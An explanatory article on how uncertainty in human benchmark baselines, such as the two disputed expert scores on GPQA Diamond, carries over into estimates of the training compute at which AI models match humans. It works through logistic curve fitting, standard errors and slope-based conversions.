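# How uncertainty in human benchmark scores carries over to estimates of the training compute at which AI models match humans

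## Reading a human-level training compute off a benchmark curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Developers do not always publish the figure, but outsiders can often work it out. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, gives a common rule for language models on its methods page, *Estimation*. Under this rule, training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed in training. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which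 gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, and a model's accuracy is the share it gets right. The human baseline is the score that a stated group of people, such as university students or specialists with a doctorate in the subject, obtained on the same benchmark, or that researchers estimate the group would obtain. The crossing compute is the amount of training compute a model needs to match the human baseline. On a graph of accuracy against training compute, it is where the models' curve crosses the human score.

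A human baseline comes from a limited number of people, so repeating the study with other people from the same group would give a somewhat different estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimates researchers would get if they repeated the study many times. If the people tested average 70% with a standard error of 4 points, about two-thirds of repeats would land within 4 points of the group's true average.

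People want the crossing compute because it helps them measure differences in human skill. Suppose novices score 35% on some test and experts 70%. The 35-point gap means little by itself, since a point on an easy test isn't worth the same as a point on a hard one. Converting both scores to training compute lets us compare the gap across tests and with the pace at which developers scale up their models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a hundredfold gap in compute between novice and expert would amount to about three years of scaling.

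### Why the compute axis is logarithmic

Growth of four- to fivefold a year multiplies compute by roughly 4,000 to 16,000 over six years. On a linear axis that includes the largest models, nearly all the others would be crowded at the left edge. A logarithmic axis spreads them out because each unit step multiplies compute by ten, which is one order of magnitude (OOM). If C is a model's training compute in FLOP, its position on the axis is x = log₁₀ C, so 10²⁴ FLOP is at 24 and 10²⁵ FLOP, one OOM larger, is at 25.

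Changes in accuracy also tend to follow the ratio between two amounts of compute more closely than the difference between them. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, looked at GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of very hard science questions, and MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems. Past 10²⁴ FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond by about 12 points. On MATH Level 5, a tenfold increase raised it by about 17 points, with much more noise. Plotted against compute, gains like these form a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis and a curve that flattens almost at once on a linear one.

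### The procedure

1. Collect models that have both a score on the benchmark and a figure for training compute.
2. Plot each model as a point, with log₁₀ C along the bottom and accuracy up the side, and fit a curve to the points.
3. Draw a horizontal line at the human baseline.
4. Find where the line meets the curve, drop straight down to the compute axis, and read off the crossing compute.

As an example of what the first step yields, the table lists a few of the GPQA Diamond results that Epoch AI published for models from 2023 and 2024. All of these results are now well behind the best.

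| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ C | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 8.1 × 10²³ | 23.9 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 24.0 | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 24.3 | 35% |
| Qwen2-72B | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 24.5 | 38% |
| Llama 3-70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 24.9 | 38% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 25.3 | 42% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25.3 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 25.6 | 51% |

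Accuracy generally rises with compute here, but the points are scattered. DeepSeek-V2 matches Nemotron-4 with about an eighteenth of the compute, and GPT-4 scores below models that used far less. The curve is fitted to these scattered points and omits many of the strongest models. Denain points out that OpenAI's o1, among others, is missing from the trend because there is no estimate of its compute.

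Epoch AI uses the same procedure for another purpose. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch's researchers fit curves to other models' scores and read off the compute that the model's own scores imply. (They warn against using these estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores, which would be circular because the estimates are themselves derived from scores.) For a human-level estimate, human scores take the place of that model's scores. People have no training compute in this sense, so the result is the amount of compute a model on that curve would need to match the human score.

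### The logistic curve and its inverse

What kind of curve should one fit? Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, start from a simple picture. A benchmark that is far too hard for a model gives it a score at the bottom of the range, and one that is far too easy gives it a score at the top. In between, accuracy rises roughly in line with ability. Smooth off the two corners and the result is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The usual formula for one is the four-parameter logistic:

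f(x) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

Here f(x) is the accuracy that the curve gives at x = log₁₀ C.

The parameter c is the chance floor, the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question. Models can score below it, as Yi-1.5-34B did with 6% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data. Denain attributes worse-than-chance results to models misunderstanding the question format. The parameter d is the ceiling, the accuracy that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. It can be below 100% because some benchmark questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key.

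The midpoint, m, is the point on the compute axis where accuracy is halfway between floor and ceiling. If a benchmark requires more compute, its whole curve is further to the right and m is larger. The steepness, k, determines how quickly the curve rises from floor to ceiling. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of the curve's height above the floor to its distance below the ceiling by exp(k), which is about 2.7 when k is 1.

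Laboratories have long used this formula. *Serum as a surrogate for salivary IgG*, a study of antibodies in sheep, uses it to relate instrument readings to each sample's dilution. Direct evidence that it suits AI benchmarks comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which fitted curves to thousands of models on six benchmarks. The researchers placed each curve so that 98% of models would lie beneath it, then checked how many later models did. With the logistic curve, that share differed from 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The logistic curve's lead over the flexible one is small, so the case for it rests at least as much on its simplicity.

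Finding the crossing compute means running the formula backwards. Call the human score h, set f(x) equal to it, and rearrange:

(h − c) / (d − h) = exp(k(x − m))

Taking logarithms of both sides then gives

x = m + (1/k) ln((h − c) / (d − h))

and the crossing compute itself is 10 to the power x. The formula works only if h lies strictly between c and d. A group of people who score at or above the ceiling has no crossing compute on that curve at all.

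In round numbers, a curve with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 95%, a midpoint of 26 and a steepness of 1 roughly follows the models in the table. If the human baseline is 70%, it is 45 points above the floor and 25 below the ceiling, a ratio of 1.8, whose natural logarithm is about 0.59. So x is 26.59, and the crossing compute is about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the compute of the largest model in the table. The crossing is beyond all the data points, so the estimate depends entirely on the shape of the formula there.

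Other formulas can produce a similar curve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 17 billion parameters for *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* and found that −ln Q = A / C^α fits well, where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They then predicted the scores of held-out models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit, with an average error of about 2 points over twelve benchmarks. This formula is just as easy to solve for compute, which gives C = (A / −ln Q)^(1/α). It has no term for the chance score, so for multiple-choice tests they first subtract the chance score from accuracy and divide by the distance from chance to 100%.

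### An early example: Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT-3

That rescaling has a precedent in an early attempt to extrapolate benchmark trends to much larger amounts of compute. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) used the results OpenAI had published for GPT-3 and seven smaller versions of it, on benchmarks in eleven categories such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. To put the benchmarks on one scale, he subtracted the score expected from random guessing from each result, then divided by the difference between the maximum score and the guessing score. On a test with a guessing score of 25% and a maximum of 95%, an accuracy of 60% becomes 0.5.

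Where a human score existed, Finnveden assumed that the maximum possible score was about 5% above it. An error in the human score would therefore have changed the scale of the vertical axis.

He plotted accuracy against loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and then converted loss into FLOP with scaling laws, formulas that OpenAI researchers had fitted to earlier training runs. He didn't plot accuracy directly against compute because all eight models had read the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed for efficient training, so their compute was a poor guide to what an efficient run could achieve. The conversion added its own error, since a second set of constants from the same OpenAI paper raised his final compute figures two- to fivefold.

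Finnveden expected accuracy to follow an S-curve. But he warned that with noisy data, it is hard to tell where such a curve will bend without many points beyond the bend, and GPT-3's results had none. So he fitted both straight lines and sigmoids. He thought the lines would reach scores above 90% too soon on most tests, since progress would probably slow before then. He preferred the sigmoids as a middle guess, but suspected that their predicted scores were too low, because the sigmoids bent soon while the trends still looked straight. He concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and would become more likely than not only after five or six.

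The forecast concerned the models of 2020, and Finnveden revisited it in 2023 with newer ones. His aim also differed slightly from estimating a crossing compute. He wanted to know when AI might transform society, and his target was near-perfect performance rather than the score of a particular group of people.

His warning about the bend has held up better. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why. The early part of an S-curve is almost purely exponential, so it contains plenty of information about the growth rate but hardly any about the ceiling or the bend, and a little noise can hide even that. When they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as the cases came in, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Their curves run over time, but the mathematics is the same with log compute on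 the axis. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) is a recent example from AI. It fits a logistic in log₁₀ C, where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It estimates ceilings only for the smallest models, because only their scores had begun to level off. The same problem makes it hard to estimate the compute needed to reach a human baseline well above the scores of existing models.

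Each crossing compute therefore depends on three uncertain inputs: the human score, which sets the height of the horizontal line; the fitted curve that crosses this line; and the compute figures, which set each model's position along the compute axis.

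## How uncertain a human benchmark score is

MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. To get a rough idea of how people do on it, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave 20 randomly chosen test problems to six university students, who had one hour and had to calculate by hand (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*). A doctoral student in computer science who doesn't like mathematics solved 8 of them. Four others solved 13, 14, 15 and 18. The sixth, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, also solved 18 and made arithmetic slips on the other two.

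Scores like these can misstate human ability for four separate reasons. The 20 problems may be easier or harder than the rest of the test. The students may be better or worse than other students like them. The way the researchers chose people or problems may raise or lower scores, for instance if only people who enjoy puzzles volunteer. And the students may belong to a different population from the one a reader takes "human performance" to describe.

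A bigger sample reduces the error from the choice of problems and people, because lucky and unlucky draws cancel out. It doesn't correct a biased way of choosing them or change the population being measured. For example, testing a thousand doctoral students instead of one tells us no more about what the average adult can do.

### The binomial standard error

Take one person, or one model, who answers n questions and gets a share p of them right. If the answers are independent of each other, the standard error is

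√(p(1 − p)/n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this formula by treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an infinite, unseen pool of similar questions. The aim is to estimate the score on the whole pool. The *GPQA* documentation page of Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 65.2% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 3.4 points. The formula gives the same standard error.

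The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For the medallist, p is 0.9 and n is 20, so the standard error is 6.7 points and the interval runs from 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For each possible true score, one works out the standard error that goes with that true score and checks whether 18 out of 20 would be a surprise. If the true score were 70%, the standard error would be 10.2 points, and a result of 90% would be just under two standard errors too high. If it were 97%, the standard error would be 3.8 points, and 90% would be a little under two standard errors too low. The whole interval comes from

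(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 18 out of 20 it runs from about 70% to 97%, and for the doctoral student's 8 out of 20 from about 22% to 61%.

Each of these intervals applies to a single person. The medallist's interval covers how their score might have differed on another 20 problems, but not how scores vary between medallists.

### When a few people give many answers

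Most human baselines pool the answers of several people. The six students gave 120 answers, of which 86 were right, an average of 72%. When calculating the standard error, it is safer to count each student, rather than each answer, as one observation. The six scores have a standard deviation of 18.6 points, and dividing by √6 gives a standard error of 7.6 points. Counting each answer separately gives a binomial standard error of 4.1 points, which is too small because the answers aren't independent. A student who solves one problem is more likely to solve the next. The 7.6-point figure still leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of problems, since all six students worked on the same 20.

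For a single model, Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into one part from the choice of questions and another from randomness in the answers. A human baseline needs a part for people as well. Suppose P people each answer the same Q questions, and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every answer is then the sum of four things:

- the overall average
- how much better or worse than average this person is
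- how much easier or harder than average this question is
- a remainder, which covers plain luck and also interactions between person and question, such as a physicist doing unusually well on a question about lasers.

The baseline is the average of all these answers. It contains P different people, Q different questions and P × Q different remainders, and averaging independent quantities divides their variance by how many there are. So

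variance of the baseline = σ²(person)/P + σ²(question)/Q + σ²(interaction)/(P × Q)

Suppose the average is 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points for people's abilities and 25 points for the questions' difficulties. The variances of ability, difficulty and the remainder must add up to p(1 − p), or 0.21, so the remainder has a standard deviation of about 37 points.

| People | Questions each | Total answers | Binomial standard error | Full standard error |
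|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 5.9 points | 9.4 points |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 1.9 points | 6.2 points |
| 3 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 0.6 points | 5.8 points |
| 30 | 200 | 6,000 | 0.6 points | 2.6 points |

If the standard deviation between people is 10 points, the standard error of a three-person average can't fall below 10/√3, or 5.8 points, however many questions they answer. Collecting 6,000 answers from 30 people instead of three more than halves the standard error. The binomial formula gives 0.6 points in both cases.

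The question term matters less if people and models answer exactly the same questions. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, so part of the error cancels in the comparison. On GPQA Diamond, a human group that answers all 198 questions, as models normally do, gets most of this benefit. The MATH students don't, because they saw only 20 problems and models are usually tested on hundreds or thousands. The question term still applies in full if the aim is to measure skill at hard science questions in general, not just at the 198 in GPQA Diamond.

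### Clustered standard errors

Social scientists have a standard way of dealing with answers that aren't independent. They sort the answers into clusters, groups within which answers tend to be right or wrong together, and compute a clustered standard error. Miller's version is

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different answers from the same cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If answers in a cluster tend to be right together or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and nothing changes.

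Miller compared ordinary and clustered standard errors on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, three times as large. On MGSM, which has the same school mathematics problems in several languages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering raised it only from 0.46 to 0.51.

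The clusters in Miller's data are passages and translated problems, but in a human baseline they are people. If each person gives m answers, and any two of their answers have correlation ρ, the clustered standard error is √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times the ordinary one. In the example with three people and 200 questions, ρ is just under 0.05, a weak correlation, but with 200 answers per person it more than triples the standard error.

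*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that automatically computes Wilson intervals, which Chandrahas cautions are valid only for independent right-or-wrong answers. For clustered data, the library repeatedly redraws whole clusters at random and measures how much the average moves. This works well with dozens of people, but with three there are only ten possible groups to redraw, so the result is very rough. The textbook alternative for small samples is the t-distribution. With three people, its 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, instead of the 1.96 used for large samples. If the three people's scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be 25 points each way.

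### What published baselines are based on

Few published baselines include enough information for any of these calculations. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected human scores from the literature to place groups of people on the same capability scale as AI models. The table below shows some of these scores. SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning, VPCT tests intuitions about simple physical scenes, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects.

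| Benchmark | Group | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Doctoral student | 40% | One person, 20 problems |
| MATH | Olympiad medallist | 90% | One person, 20 problems |
| SimpleBench | Non-specialists | 83.7% | Nine people |
| VPCT | Volunteers | 100% | Three people |
| MMLU | Online crowd workers | 34.5% | Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| MMLU | Experts | 89.8% | An estimate by the benchmark's authors |
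| GPQA Diamond | Experts | 81.2% | Experts who checked the questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Experts | 69.7% | Sources disagree |

VPCT's human score is perfect, so there is no spread from which to estimate its standard error. The binomial formula gives zero, which can't be right for three people. For SimpleBench, the part of the standard error that comes from differences between people is the standard deviation of their scores divided by three. That would be about 3 points if the standard deviation were 10 points, or 6 if it were as large as the MATH students'.

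The expert score on MMLU, 89.8%, has no sampling error because no experts sat the test. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, estimated it from real candidates' scores on the exams that supplied some of the questions. They used the 95th-percentile score, which was around 87% for the US medical licensing exam, and made what they call an "educated guess" where no such figure existed. The 89.8% therefore describes someone who would outscore 95% of candidates on each exam, in all 57 subjects. Few if any such people exist, and a typical doctor or lawyer would score lower even in their own field.

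The Policy Lab compares the human MATH scores with models' scores on Level 5, the hardest of the benchmark's five levels, but the students' 20 problems came from all levels. Both human scores are therefore probably too high for Level 5, and testing more students on the same mixture of problems wouldn't correct this.

### The two expert scores on GPQA Diamond

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists to be hard to answer even with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% of them right, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. Diamond is a subset of 198 questions. For a question to be included, both experts who checked it had to answer correctly and most non-experts had to answer wrongly. *Auditing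 LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the same condition for the experts.

Sources use two different expert scores for Diamond. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses 81.2%, which it describes as the baseline of the expert validators, the people who checked the questions. Others use 69.7%. The 11.5-point difference corresponds to nearly a tenfold difference in compute at the slope Epoch AI found for this benchmark.

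The 81.2% is too high as an estimate of what other experts would score, because the experts' answers were used to help select the questions. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all GPQA questions are equally hard and an expert has a 65% chance of answering each correctly. By chance, there will be about 42% of the questions that both experts answer correctly. Their combined score on those questions is 100%, but a new expert would still score 65% on them.

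Real questions differ in difficulty, so keeping only those that both experts get right also favors easier questions. Say experts have a 90% chance on half the questions and a 40% chance on the other half. The average is again 65%, but most of the questions that both experts get right are easy ones. A new expert would score about 82% on the selected questions, compared with 100% for the first two experts. About 17 points of the rise from 65% to 100% therefore come from easier questions and would recur with new experts, while the rest is luck.

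These examples raise a puzzle about the published figure. If the rule had worked exactly as described, the validators' score on Diamond would be 100%, not 81.2%. Either the selection let in some questions that an expert had got wrong, or the score comes from a different set of answers. The direction of the bias is clear in either case, but its size isn't. (The same rule lowered the non-experts' score on Diamond to below what guessing would give.)

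The origin of the 69.7% is less certain. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model, says that the company recruited experts with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions, but gives neither their score nor their number. According to a press report excerpted in Human Progress' *In Awe Scientists Impressed by Latest ChatGPT Model o1*, OpenAI put the score at just under 70%, and the Policy Lab likewise attributes 69.7% to experts recruited by OpenAI. Inspect Evals, however, credits the 69.7% to the original GPQA paper, and OpenAI in effect did the same in 2025. Its *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* mentions an expert baseline of 70% in connection with the benchmark's release in 2023, and the accompanying paper, *FrontierScience*, cites the GPQA paper for that baseline.

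The 69.7% score more likely comes from experts OpenAI recruited itself. OpenAI did run such a test, the press report gives the same number, and the expert scores that other sources trace to the GPQA authors are 65%, 74% and 81.2%. If so, 69.7% is the better estimate of how a newly recruited expert would do, because these experts had no part in choosing the questions. One would also expect a drop from 81.2% to 69.7% once luck in the selection no longer raises the score. But the two groups may have differed in skill, motivation or time allowed, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

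Nobody outside OpenAI can compute a proper standard error for the 69.7% without knowing the number of experts. If the company collected one answer per question, the binomial formula gives 3.3 points, and the true figure would be larger if a few people answered most of the questions. The score equals 138 right answers out of 198, but this is only weak evidence for one answer per question, since about one in five percentages with one decimal place match a whole number of right answers out of 198.

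Errors in the answer key affect both scores. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports a new review of the 198 Diamond questions by 20 specialists, 17 of them with doctorates. It marks seven questions as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the question writers. An expert who is right about all seven could lose up to 3.5 points.

### Differences that do not average out

The standard error covers only the random part of the uncertainty. Testing more people brings the score closer to the true average for the group tested, under the procedure and answer key used. If the group, procedure or answer key is wrong for the purpose, a larger sample doesn't remove the resulting bias.

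The way a test is given can bias the score, and the standard error doesn't account for this risk. In the experiments for *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people gave 513 answers to GPQA Diamond questions and got 38.2% right, with a binomial standard error of about 2 points. But the interface always displayed the correct answer first, so anyone who noticed could have scored higher than their knowledge allowed. Probably few people noticed, because the score is far below 100% and the same participants had no general habit of choosing the first option, which they chose only 20.9% of the time on other tests with the options in random order.

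The answer key can matter even more on questions of judgement. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) recruited 117 people, a large sample for this field, to answer 30 items from each of nine benchmarks. On a task of telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, people agreed with the key only 45% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A model with the same score would disagree with whoever wrote the key as often as people did.

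Some human baselines are the score of a group rather than an individual. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that the human scores for SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, came from majority votes. On several tasks, five crowd workers answered each of 100 sampled questions, and the most common answer counted. If each worker is right 80% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. Workers tend to get the same questions wrong, so the real gain is smaller, but it can still be large. For ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, the Policy Lab lists 77% for average crowd workers and 98% for a panel, which gets credit for a puzzle if at least two of its members solve it.

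One shouldn't average such figures or treat the distance between them as a standard error. The midpoint of 77% and 98% is 87.5%, which is neither a person's score nor a panel's. It makes more sense to estimate a separate crossing compute for each definition, with its own interval. The same goes for the two GPQA Diamond scores, at least until someone establishes where the 69.7% came from.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, suggests defining the human baseline in advance. It would use a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school diploma. They would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools, and researchers would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The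 standard error would then refer to a clearly defined population, and "human level" could mean the median adult in it. The framework also considers requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Baselines such as the medallist's 90% on MATH have the same weakness.

The proposal suits tests of general abilities better than tests of specialist knowledge. Most educated adults would be guessing on GPQA Diamond, so the median would be close to 25% however many people took part. To estimate how much compute it takes to match a chemist, researchers would still have to recruit enough chemists to reduce the person term.

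## How the slope of the curve turns accuracy points into orders of magnitude

Suppose researchers put a human baseline at 70% when the group's true average is 65%. The horizontal line marking the baseline then meets the benchmark curve too far to the right, so the crossing compute comes out too large. This error is small where the curve is steep, but where it is shallow, 5 points of accuracy can correspond to half an order of magnitude of compute or more.

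### The error-over-slope rule

Zoom in on the crossing until the curve looks straight. The true crossing and the mistaken one are now two corners of a small right-angled triangle. Its vertical side is the error in the human score, Δh. Its horizontal side is the resulting error along the compute axis, Δx, measured in OOMs. The piece of curve between the two crossings is the sloping side. If the curve rises by β points per OOM at this place (its local slope), then β = Δh/Δx, and so

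Δx = Δh / β

The error in log₁₀ C equals the error in the human score divided by the local slope of the curve. The same division converts a standard error in accuracy points into a standard error in orders of magnitude. Statisticians call this the delta method, and it works well as long as the curve is nearly straight over the width of the error.

An error of s OOMs multiplies the crossing compute in FLOP by 10^s if the human score is too high, and divides it by 10^s if the score is too low. Half an OOM is a factor of 3.2. Because s is in the exponent, doubling the error in points squares the factor. If an error of 6 points triples the compute, an error of 12 points multiplies it by nine.

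The rule treats the slope as known, although it is itself an estimate from scattered models.

### What a point is worth on two benchmarks

Denain estimated that accuracy rises by about 12 points per order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute on GPQA Diamond, for models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and by about 17 on MATH Level 5. Dividing differences in accuracy by these slopes gives the following conversions.

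| Error in human score | GPQA Diamond, OOMs | GPQA Diamond, factor | MATH Level 5, OOMs | MATH Level 5, factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.17 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| 5 points | 0.42 | 2.6 | 0.29 | 2.0 |
| 10 points | 0.83 | 6.8 | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| 20 points | 1.67 | 46 | 1.18 | 15 |

Each accuracy point changes the estimated training compute at which models match humans by about 21% on GPQA Diamond and 15% on MATH Level 5. These changes compound, so a 20-point difference on GPQA Diamond changes the estimate by a factor of 46.

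The standard errors of real human baselines often fall in the middle of this table. If OpenAI's experts gave one answer to each GPQA Diamond question, their score has a standard error of 3.3 points. At 12 points per OOM, that is 0.27 OOM, or a factor of 1.9 in compute. If the standard deviation of people's abilities is 10 points, the average of three people has a standard error of at least 5.8 points, which at the same slope is 0.48 OOM, or a factor of three.

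### The two expert scores on GPQA Diamond

The two published expert scores, 69.7% and 81.2%, differ by 11.5 points, which is more than either of these standard errors. On a straight line with a slope of 12 points per order of magnitude (OOM), reaching the higher score takes 11.5/12 = 0.96 OOM more compute, or about nine times as much.

Llama 3.1-405B scored 51% with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A line through that point that rises 12 points per OOM reaches 69.7% at about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and 81.2% at about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which are 1.56 and 2.52 OOMs above Llama's compute. Starting from another model would change both amounts but not the ratio between them, because shifting the whole line left or right moves both crossings by the same number of OOMs.

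Erben, Negele and colleagues estimated that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a ninefold difference amounts to about a year and a half of scaling. The choice of expert score also affects whether a model counts as surpassing experts. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that o1 had scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, surpassing the experts the company had recruited, but that score is about 4 points below the 81.2% achieved by the experts who checked the questions.

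### The slope of a logistic curve

A straight line can't continue forever because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The slope of an S-curve varies along its length, and for a logistic curve it has a simple formula.

Write the curve as f = c + (d − c)σ, where c is the chance floor, d is the ceiling, and σ = 1/(1 + exp(−k(x − m))) is the fraction of the way from floor to ceiling. The derivative of σ with respect to x is kσ(1 − σ), so the slope of f is k(d − c)σ(1 − σ). Since σ = (f − c)/(d − c) and 1 − σ = (d − f)/(d − c), this becomes

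β = k(f − c)(d − f)/(d − c)

The slope is proportional to the distance above the floor times the distance below the ceiling. It is greatest at the midpoint, where both distances are half of d − c and the slope is k(d − c)/4. The slope approaches zero near the floor and the ceiling, because one of the distances does.

If GPQA Diamond has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and a steepest slope of 12 points per OOM (Denain's figure), then k × 0.75/4 = 0.12, so k is 0.64 per OOM. At an accuracy of 90%, the slope is 0.64 × 0.65 × 0.10/0.75, or about 5.5 points per OOM. A one-point error there changes the estimated compute by about 50%, compared with 21% at the midpoint.

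The two expert scores are on the upper half of this curve, so the gap between them is wider than on the straight line. For a gap this large, it is better to run the logistic backwards at both scores than to rely on the slope at one of them:

- At 69.7%, the ratio (h − c)/(d − h) is 0.447/0.303, or 1.48, and its natural logarithm is 0.389.
- At 81.2%, the ratio is 0.562/0.188, or 2.99, and its natural logarithm is 1.095.

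The logarithms differ by 0.706, and dividing this difference by 0.64 gives 1.10 OOMs, or a factor of about 13. The midpoint m cancels in the subtraction, so one can estimate the gap without knowing how much compute either score requires.

One reason to keep the straight line here is that Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* gives some weight to the possibility that benchmark trends stay straight until around 80–90% of the maximum. On his scale, where 0% is random guessing and 100% is the maximum score, a GPQA Diamond score of 81.2% is at 75%. If trends do stay straight that far, both expert scores are on the straight part and the factor is nine.

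### Where the slope vanishes in practice

Some benchmark curves are already flat. Zhang and colleagues fitted logistic curves to the scores of the most capable models of their time. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond clearly rose with compute, but they saw no gain from additional compute on MATH Level 5. This need not contradict Denain's 17 points per OOM, because Denain described the general trend, while Zhang and colleagues traced the upper edge of the scores, where small models can do as well as large ones. Denain also called the MATH Level 5 trend much noisier than the one for GPQA Diamond.

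They found the same flattening on an older public leaderboard with six tests. By the third period they examined, more compute brought little or no gain on any test except MMLU.

With a slope of 17 points per order of magnitude (OOM), a 5-point error in the human score doubles or halves the crossing compute. With a slope of 1, the same error shifts it by 5 OOMs, a factor of 100,000. The shift in OOMs is the error divided by the slope, so as the slope approaches zero, the result has no practical meaning. A better human study can't solve this problem, because even a tiny remaining error would shift the crossing compute by many OOMs.

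### Lowering the ceiling

Scores on a benchmark with faulty questions may level off below 100%. Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of GPQA Diamond questions may be invalid, according to LabIndex, a directory of AI benchmarks. If models could never get credit for those questions, the ceiling would be about 92%.

Suppose the ceiling is 92% and the steepest slope is still 12 points per OOM. The curve now spans only 67 points from floor to ceiling, so k rises to 0.48/0.67, or 0.716. The two ratios become 2.00 and 5.20, and their logarithms differ by 0.954. Dividing by 0.716 gives 1.33 OOMs, or a factor of about 21. Lowering the ceiling by 8 points therefore raises the factor from 13 to about 21, with both human scores unchanged.

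The table of local slopes shows where the difference comes from.

| Accuracy | Slope with ceiling of 100% | Slope with ceiling of 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 10.7 | 11.2 |
| 60% | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 70% | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| 80% | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 1.4 |

Up to 60% accuracy, the two curves have nearly the same slope, so models that score in this range provide little evidence about which ceiling is right. At 80% the slopes differ by a quarter, and at 90% they differ fourfold. The ceiling therefore hardly affects the conversion from accuracy to compute for a human baseline of 60%, but it is the most important number in the calculation for a baseline of 90%.

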